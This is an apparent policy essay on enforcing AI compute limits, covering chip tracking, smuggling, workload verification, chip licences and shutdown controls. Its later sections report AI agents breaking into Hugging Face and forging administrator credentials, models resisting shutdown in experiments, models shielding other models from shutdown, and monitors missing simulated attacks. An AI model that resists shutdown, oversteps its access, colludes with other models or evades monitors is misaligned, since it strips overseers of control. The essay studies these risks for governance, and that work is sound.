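Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), warned that this could derail regulation based on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this concern on published benchmark results. Getting the same performance with a tenth of the training compute required roughly 25 times as much compute at run time, though the token counts in the main example imply a factor of about 14. Extra reasoning also stopped helping after a point, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given reasoning budget. So longer reasoning loosens a 10²⁴ limit, but probably does not let a small model overtake a much larger one.

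The reasoning could weaken the limit more if developers use it as training material. A model can work through hard problems at length, and the developer can then train a successor on its best answers. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls about 73-fold a year, so this material is getting much cheaper to produce. Regulators could try to limit run-time compute too, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that better algorithms would weaken that limit in the same way.

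Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger "teacher" model, is a related problem because the teacher's training compute does not count towards the limit. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for much larger models, which is far from certain, a run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model with most of the abilities of one trained with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The MIRI draft partly deals with this by letting inspectors see the training data for runs above 10²². A drafter could also forbid training on the outputs of any model trained with more compute than the limit allows, but nobody would be checking runs below 10²².

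Models already above the line make all of this easier, because developers can use them as teachers or as starting points for further training. Anyone can download the open-weight ones, including developers in countries that refuse to join, and more are released each year that passes without an agreement.

### What would stay legal

Under MIRI's draft, most people could keep using AI much as they did before the halt. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, and users could improve their prompts, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. Anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could also authorise larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving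 cars, medical technology and safety evaluations.

Chip factories could keep operating if inspectors could track every AI chip they made, although the governing council could cap yearly output. Private companies could keep their data centres. Frontier developers would no longer be allowed to train general-purpose models more capable than their existing ones, which would remove much of the reason for their current investment.

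The permission to run existing models may need rethinking. Scher and colleagues included it because existing models in August 2025 did not seem capable of contributing much to building superintelligence. METR has since estimated faster progress at Anthropic, which makes that harder to assume. The draft's research ban would cover work done by an AI as well as by a person. But inspectors would have to pick out a copy of a model that was designing its successor among thousands of other copies doing ordinary programming.

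## Finding the chips and checking compliance

A limit on training compute will restrain rivals only if each can check that the others obey it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, divides this checking according to four ways a government could cheat. It could lie about what its declared chips did, openly report forbidden work hoping nobody notices, run extra work on declared chips, or use chips it never declared. A government that cheats will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch, so if they catch 90% of violations at declared data centres but only 30% at hidden ones, the whole system catches about 30%.

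The RAND design is meant to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand of the chips in the earlier example would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. An inspectorate that followed the RAND design could therefore miss a run that breaks the treaty.

### The factories an inspectorate would watch

Few companies can make the parts of a leading AI chip. The finest circuit patterns require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. It sold 44 in 2024. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

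Inspectors at these companies' factories could count new chips as they leave and follow a random sample from owner to owner until someone destroys them. Counting would need no new technology, but it would reveal how much each company sells and to whom. It would also miss the millions of chips already in use, whose owners would have to declare them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), MIRI's main report on verification, also favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Such a centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. But the chips have to come from the same few factories, however many sites there are.

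This works less well for chips that China makes for itself. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is about a tenth of the 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues. The Huawei figure is a US estimate of a rival's output and is now well over a year old. China also may not have made every part itself. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tighter export controls, notes that TSMC came under investigation after its chips were found in a Huawei AI processor.

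China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so its factories rely on older equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. The more China makes for itself, the more a treaty will depend on China letting inspectors into its factories.

### What the smuggling cases reveal

The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and smuggling gives some idea of how well governments track chips today. The most instructive case is a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. As *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recounts, prosecutors allege that the men shipped servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One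 of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency, relayed an NBC report that three people indicted in March, apparently in the same case, had allegedly moved $2.5 billion worth of servers and other technology to China. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips, enough to train the 2024 model from the earlier example in about 17 days.

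Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled in total. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. FDD Action cites a February 2026 Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced.

An indictment is only an allegation, and FDD Action has a policy to promote. But even the low end of the 2024 estimate far exceeds the 16 chips that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored in any one place. The smugglers also faced weak opposition, since the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Treaty inspectors would have better access, but they might face a government rather than a smuggling ring.

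### Registering chips and checking where they are

Once chips leave the factory, an inspectorate needs a register of who owns each one and where it should be. No central register exists, but Avellar and Grunewald propose one for exported chips and several ways to check it that governments could introduce within about a year.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Maturity | What it exposes |
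|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping and ownership records | Chips whose paperwork does not add up | Forged papers and hidden resales | In partial use | Customers and order sizes |
| On-site inspection | Missing or fake equipment | Changes between visits | In use | The layout and contents of the site |
| Live video inspection | Much the same, at lower cost | Staged or AI-generated scenes | Nuclear inspectors use similar systems | Part of the site |
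| Request to return a chip | Chips no longer in the right country | Misuse of chips that are where they should be | Untried | Very little |
| Measuring reply delays | Chips running too far from their declared location | Chips in transit, in storage or switched off | Prototype | A rough location |

A return request would give the owner of a randomly chosen chip 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Random checks like this can be powerful. If a fraction *f* of a company's chips has gone missing and inspectors ask for *k* of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is

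1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 5% of the chips are missing, 60 requests have a 95% chance of revealing the loss. Avellar and Grunewald consider the burden small because data centres already replace faulty chips, which in one study meant about 0.45% of their chips a year. At that rate, a site with 16,000 chips would replace about 72 a year, so 60 requests would nearly double a small workload.

Delay measurements can show roughly where a chip is without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because network traffic also causes delays. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to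 $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version of this system for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

They rate the method highly effective, which seems right for smugglers who want to avoid extra cost and risk. The rating is less convincing for a government with the skill and money to attack the chips themselves, because each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software versions as feasible in the near term but says that versions with strong protection against tampering need more research.

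In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without a key, using tiny manufacturing differences that affect how each chip runs a test program. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200s, the test matched a chip to its earlier results 98.8% of the time, and every time when they used the better of two runs. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of just 0.35%, or 10 milliseconds, would add 1,000 kilometres to the uncertainty about the chip's location. A test on 24 chips also doesn't show that the method can tell millions apart, or that a chip's fingerprint stays the same as it ages and heats up.

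### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require some of these checks for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. In July, Senator Banks's office (2026) republished an article predicting that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) says Bloomberg reported on 8 December that the House's defence bill included it and that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days.

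The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be delay measurements, but periodic audits would also count, so the text is looser than the bill's reputation as a chip-tracking law suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and that a company with notice has time to prepare. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by choosing random visits or combining several checks.

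The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three companies that develop location technology support the bill, but they would profit from it.

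The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and would give hackers new ways into the chips. The hacking risk depends on the method used. Software that only answers location requests gives an attacker less to exploit than software that lets someone control the chip remotely, and an audit adds nothing to the chip.

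As a step towards a treaty, the Act would test whether location checks work on real chips and against real smugglers. But it covers only exports, so it would not track chips inside the United States, where many of the largest training runs take place, or chips that China makes for its own use. China is unlikely to accept a treaty that tracks only one side's chips.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

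A large data centre is hard to conceal because it draws a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example need about 20 megawatts. Analysts could look for unexplained demand on the electricity grid, warm buildings in infrared satellite images, and purchases of transformers and cooling equipment. Company accounts can also reveal spending that does not match the declared business. Satellite images expose few commercial secrets, but grid records and company accounts expose more.

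These methods work much less well on smaller sites. At the same power per chip, 1,000 chips draw 1.25 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory, but they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's treaty, in 29 days. A group of 16 chips draws 20 kilowatts, about as much as 16 average American homes. Monitoring power and heat can therefore help find a secret frontier laboratory, but it cannot enforce a low compute limit by itself.

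Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting facilities that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency learned from this and now considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear activities. An AI inspectorate would similarly need to compare chip sales, power use, construction and staff movements, and would need the right to visit suspicious sites.

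Intelligence agencies can search without the other government's permission. They have experience doing this, and the nuclear agency has often learned of violations from them. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a site, and other countries may doubt a rival's word. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. That is reasonable while the two are rivals, but it offers little protection if they agree to ignore each other's violations.

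### Checking what declared chips are doing

Even if inspectors find every chip, they still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. None of the main technical checks can fully do this yet.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Maturity | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors outside the chip | Whether a chip is training a model | Some disguised training, and the exact amount of computation | Tests on single chips | Possibly some details of the model |
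| The chip's own readings | Whether a chip is training a model | Training behind falsified readings | Tests on nine chip models | No weights or training data |
| Network monitoring | Traffic that does not match the declared work | Work whose results stay inside | A design, not yet built | Digital fingerprints, then selected records |
| Re-running samples | False accounts of declared work | Work that nobody declared | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Weights, code and data, inside that data centre |
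| Security features inside chips | Any computation that the chip records | Work on chips with weak or no protection | Early versions exist, with known flaws | Little, unless someone breaks the protection |

Training leaves a recognisable pattern because the chip regularly pauses its calculations to update the model's weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs, using readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Accuracy was between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads of a kind new to the software. An inspector would also need to be sure that the operator had not falsified the readings, which requires protections that today's chips lack.

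A highly accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms. The software wrongly flagged about 3% of innocent workloads. If an inspectorate used it to check 10,000 workloads, ten of which were secret training, it would catch nearly all ten but also raise about 306 false alarms, so only about three alarms in a hundred would be real. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by making the test less sensitive, but then they would miss more violations.

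An inspector who uses their own sensor does not need to trust the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The software detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule.

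The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It learns the electrical signature of the declared work and flags anything else, rather than learning what forbidden training looks like. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 16,000 monitored chips would raise about 1,800 false alarms an hour. The monitor also fails without warning if the operator can corrupt the original recording. Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it, as a government probably would.

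Recognising training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relationship:

power = operations per second × energy per operation + overhead

An inspector can measure the power but not the other three quantities. The same energy could power a little inefficient work or a lot of efficient work. In calculations based on measurements of Nvidia's older A100 chips, even a perfect power meter could fail to rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% when inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions.

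In a large data centre with 16,000 chips, 5.9% equals the work of about 940 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month. This is an upper bound, and a real cheat might achieve less. But a treaty with a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations could not rely on power meters to enforce it at the largest sites.

Network monitoring focuses on the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every outside connection to turn the traffic into short digital fingerprints. The inspector stores the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. The formula for returned chips applies here too, so if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200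 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The design is attractive because the inspector does not read the operator's traffic and neither side has to trust the other's processors. But it covers only the building's outside connections, so a secretly trained model could still be used inside. Until developers can make a model's outputs exactly repeatable, some information could also leave hidden in legitimate outputs. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which makes it a good candidate for government funding.

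Scher and Thiergart suggest a blunter network restriction, in which inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but limit their connection to everything else. The connection would carry enough data to answer users' questions but not enough to train a large model efficiently across many groups. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. A group could still train a smaller model by itself, but at the speed in the earlier example, 128 chips would take about 226 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have time to notice.

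Inspectors can test whether an operator's account of its computation is true by repeating randomly chosen parts and comparing the results. This is the most direct check on declared work, but it requires access to the operator's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a jointly secured data centre, where the inspectors control the computers and the operator controls what leaves the building, ideally only a short verdict. The two sides would have to agree on every machine and cable, which could take years.

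Security features inside the chips could record everything the chips compute, and some proposals would also have them block unapproved work. The UK's AI Security Institute has used an early form of this protection to run confidential tests with Anthropic. But researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technology in 2024. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

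### Asking the people who work there

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews much sooner than most technical checks. An inspectorate could meet staff regularly and offer rewards and protection to anyone who reports a violation. It would have to keep to a narrow set of agreed questions to limit the risk of staff revealing trade secrets.

Large projects are vulnerable to whistleblowers because many people know about them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18%. A government could also threaten potential whistleblowers or their families, and people who work together may all believe the project is justified. Whistleblowing will become less effective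 as AI takes over more of the research, although data centres will still need builders and technicians for some time.

### How much several checks help each other

Baker and colleagues group the checks into six layers: features inside chips, network monitoring, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of each could verify compliance by itself. Suppose, much less optimistically, that each layer misses half of all violations. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss the same violation is

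0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

In reality, the layers share weaknesses. A government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach staff for interviews, and a flaw in the software that analyses the evidence could affect several layers at once. If one violation in ten has some feature that defeats all six layers, the system misses at least 10% of violations, more than six times the ideal figure.

Some layers may also be irrelevant to a particular violation, as a sensor at a declared site can't detect a secret one. If only chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence can expose hidden data centres, and each misses half of them, the three together will miss 12.5% even if their failures are independent. This is a reason to spend more on tracking chips than on a sixth way to monitor sites that inspectors already visit.

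Adding layers also adds false alarms. If each of the six layers has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest country in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. If the inspectorate waits for alarms from two layers before making a formal accusation, the chance of accusing an honest country falls to about 3%, but the chance of catching a real violation also falls, from 98% to 89%. A single alarm could still justify a quick visit.

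Scher and Thiergart point out that most of the technical layers are years from being ready, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. If governments needed a halt next year, they could count chips, install cameras, station inspectors in large data centres and interview staff. This would expose much more of their industry to rivals than mature sensors and secure chips would. Funding those tools early would therefore make a future agreement less intrusive and probably easier to accept.

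## Technical ways to switch AI systems off

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run need a way to stop it, and a company that finds its AI agents in somebody else's network needs a way to stop them. The developer can usually act first because it controls the software that runs the model. If the developer fails, the owner of the computers can cut them off. Future chips could also be designed to stop working unless someone keeps renewing their licence. Once an AI system has spread across the internet, the remaining options are much worse.

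### The developer's own controls

A language model only produces outputs such as text, and a separate program, often called a harness, carries out the actions they describe. A developer can therefore stop an agent by stopping the harness, regardless of what the model writes. The developer can also revoke the agent's credentials, take the whole model offline or block access to its weights.

Revoking credentials is the most selective of these methods. MuleSoft's tool can block a single request or session, Axios reports. But revocation fails if the agent can make new credentials. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had obtained a server's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. Engineers would have had to replace the key as well as cancel any stolen passwords. On 9 July, an agent had taken control of an application belonging to a customer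 of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI could stop the agent, but any program it left behind could have kept running because OpenAI did not control that machine.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June would have had to pause it if in doubt, provided that OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The company has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

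Thirty minutes is quick for people, but agents can act much faster. During the attack, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems. This would suit internal tests best, because a false alarm there would only waste computing time and frustrate researchers. Cutting off a hospital's software by mistake would be far worse, so a developer might want a person to confirm that kind of shutdown.

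A fast response only helps if monitoring detects the problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so these figures may not describe its current monitoring.

OpenAI is also trying to make emergency shutdowns less necessary. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company now rewards models in training for stopping safely, or asking for help, when a task is broken or impossible.

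### Whether models resist being shut down

The most comprehensive experiment on this question comes from the nonprofit Palisade Research. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it subverted the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

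Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, recounts that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when not instructed to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though that prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

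Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied 7% of the time with no warning about shutdown and 84% of the time when told in advance to allow it. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 trials. It did so even when told that a newer model would replace it. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini.

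Zero failures in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, three or four of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face attack would not have complied. The models may also have treated the test as a game. In a third of the cases without a warning where Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

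Both teams think that the models resisted mainly to finish the task rather than to survive. A commenter on the DeepMind post found this less reassuring, arguing that an AI can finish almost any task more reliably if nobody turns it off, so clearer instructions fix one case without removing the underlying reason to resist. Thorstad replies to this kind of argument that an AI may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh finishing the task. He also points out that the Palisade experiment used a single harmless task and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He is right that this is weak evidence about how a future system would behave in a catastrophe, but for someone trying to stop an agent today, whether it stops matters more than its motive.

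Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, in which models protected other models from shutdown without being asked. The article also cites Google DeepMind research that traced many earlier findings of this kind to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tries to make shutdown tests more realistic by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work, in six scenarios that resemble real interruptions. The agent can check a digital signature on each request, which matters because an agent that obeyed every "stop" message would be easy to sabotage.

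*The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that an instruction to allow shutdown is only one more input to the model's decision. If a model writes that it refuses to stop, that text has no effect until the harness acts on it, so the stop control belongs in the harness. This works as long as the agent cannot take over the machine that runs the harness, which is another reason to keep shutdown controls on separate machines.

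### Cloud providers and electricity

If a developer can't or won't stop a model that runs in the cloud, the cloud provider can suspend the developer's account, disconnect the servers from the network or switch them off. None of these steps requires the model or the developer to cooperate.

Finding every machine is the harder part. If a model runs at ten sites, and each independently has a 95% chance of shutting it down within an hour, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%. OpenAI missed one version of its research model for days, even on its own systems.

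Cutting the electricity is cruder. Large data centres usually have backup batteries and diesel generators, so someone has to switch those off too. A power cut also shuts down every other customer's computers in the building. An operator who knows which racks of servers are involved can do much less damage by turning off only those, so providers have good reason to keep accurate records of what runs where.

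### How a chip licence works

A government cannot order a power cut in another country, and location checks can show that a chip is missing but cannot stop it from working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes getting around these limits by building a security module into each chip. The module would check that the chip's built-in software was genuine and up to date, and that the chip had a current operating licence from its manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. Some commercial hardware already uses licences of this kind.

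Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a version that would be harder to tamper with. It would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each in charge of a simple function that the chip needs, such as routing data. A licence would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and does no work.
2. Each block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner sends to the licensing authority.
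3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, the block stops working and the chip can no longer compute properly.

The owner cannot reuse an old licence because the random number changes every time. The authority can stop a chip by declining to sign a new licence. This works even if the chip is hidden and disconnected from the internet, where an "off" signal could not reliably reach it. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100. Petrie's paper describes a design rather than a working chip.

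Other proposals would let chips be restricted without being switched off. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) suggests adding flexible hardware guarantees to chips so that they could automatically enforce rules agreed by several countries and show compliance without revealing private data. One possible rule, described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), would limit how many AI chips can connect to each other. This would obstruct large training runs but still let small groups of chips serve users. However, a more flexible mechanism is also more complicated, which gives attackers more places to look for flaws.

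### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence stops chips sooner but makes a failure of the licensing system more damaging. The table uses the 16,000 chips from the earlier example. It assumes that the chips run constantly, that each renews its licence only on expiry, and that expiry dates are evenly spread.

| Licence length | Average delay in stopping a chip | Longest delay | What 16,000 chips could compute in the longest delay | Chips that stop during a three-day licensing outage |
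|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations | 10% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 43% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 5.5 × 10²³ operations | 100% |

If licences lasted 30 days, a developer whose chips had just renewed could still perform, after the decision to stop, about 17 times the number of operations that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a training run. One-day licences would keep the developer below that limit, but a three-day outage of the licensing system would shut down every licensed chip in the world.

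Renewing early would solve much of this problem. If the authority renewed each chip's seven-day allowance daily, every chip would have at least six days left when an outage began. A three-day outage would then not stop any chips, and the longest delay in stopping a chip would still be seven days. The average delay would rise from 3.5 days to about 6.5, which seems acceptable for enforcing a lasting halt, but not for stopping an attack in progress. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

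Petrie's design measures the allowance in operations rather than days. An idle chip keeps its allowance, so its owner could save a month's worth of computing for later. The allowance resets to zero if the chip loses power, so a brief blackout during a licensing outage could disable a chip with weeks of computing left.

### The objections to built-in switches

Chipmakers and some security specialists object that a built-in switch is a weakness that somebody will eventually exploit. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips should have no kill switches or back doors, and that adding them would be a gift to hackers. CyberScoop likens AI kill switches to the Clipper Chip, which put people's secrets at risk, but concedes that a kill switch instead puts their service at risk.

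CNAS replies that licences do not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. A later CNAS paper (2024) cites the Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a design that enforces rules on the device while protecting the customer's privacy. Petrie's blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who took one apart would find no secret to steal. These answers address the fear of spying fairly well, but the fear of sabotage less well. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable every chip that depended on them. Backups in several countries would reduce that risk but give thieves more targets.

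Splitting control of the keys among several parties makes theft harder. Suppose five governments each hold a key and any three can sign a licence. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that thieves get at least three is about one in 100,000. The same rule decides who can turn the chips off:

- If three signatures are enough, any three governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign.
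- If all five must sign, any one government can stop them alone.
- If one signature is enough, any one government can keep them running against the wishes of the other four.

Foreign customers may also refuse to buy chips that someone else can switch off. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and CyberScoop warns that mandatory switches would reinforce European fears of depending on American technology. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes publishing the designs and sharing control to address this distrust. Buyers would still have to trust that the factory had followed the published design, so Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. That might satisfy a government, but few private customers could do it.

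The owner of a chip has plenty of time to attack it. CNAS acknowledges that existing security features were not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Petrie relies on redundancy, so that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A flaw shared by all the blocks would remove this protection, so he recommends several independent designs on each chip. He mainly aims to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and he treats stopping a government from openly unlocking its own chips as a more ambitious goal. A treaty between rival powers would have to deal with that harder case, so it would still need inspectors.

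### The chips already in use

No widely used AI chip is publicly known to have all the features that a secure operating licence requires. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Factories would then have to make the new chips, and data centres would have to install them.

The faster the world's AI computing power grew, the sooner the older chips would become a small share of it. If every new chip had the feature and total computing power grew tenfold every two years, the rate in the forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite, the older chips' share would fall to 32% after one year and 10% after two. Including development time, reaching 10% would take about three and a half to six years from the start of work. If computing power only doubled each year, the older chips' share would take more than three years to fall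 to 10%, and the whole process would take about five to seven years.

Even a small share of old chips could break a strict limit. RAND used four million H100s in its estimate of replacement costs. If 1% of them escaped control, those 40,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours. Besides controlling new chips, a halt would therefore have to track old ones, move them to monitored sites or destroy them.

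CNAS suggests starting with a software update that adds a basic licence to chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. This could begin much sooner, but it would be easier to defeat. The next step would be chips that show signs of tampering, which inspectors could look for on their visits. This order seems sensible because each stage is useful even if the next one is delayed.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

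A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers because users never receive the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without the developer. The developer can remove the original file and ask cloud companies not to host the model, but neither step deletes copies on private drives. Even if the authorities found 99.9% of 100,000 downloaded copies, the owners of the remaining 100 could make more.

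Chip licences would only partly help. The 800 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. That is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, so an unmonitored cluster could run the model. Smaller models can run on home computers, which CNAS would mostly exempt from licensing.

Petrie mentions that future licences might restrict a chip to running approved models. This could block even altered copies of a banned model, but someone would have to approve every model run on a licensed chip. Barnett and colleagues list the less intrusive idea of building models that work only on particular hardware, so that stolen weights would be useless elsewhere. They judge that this idea does not yet have a working prototype, and it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

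### Last resorts against an AI loose on the internet

The worst case is an AI system that copies itself across the world's computers and threatens people on a large scale. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examined three responses that the United States might be able to carry out worldwide, quickly and on its own, and found none of them reliable.

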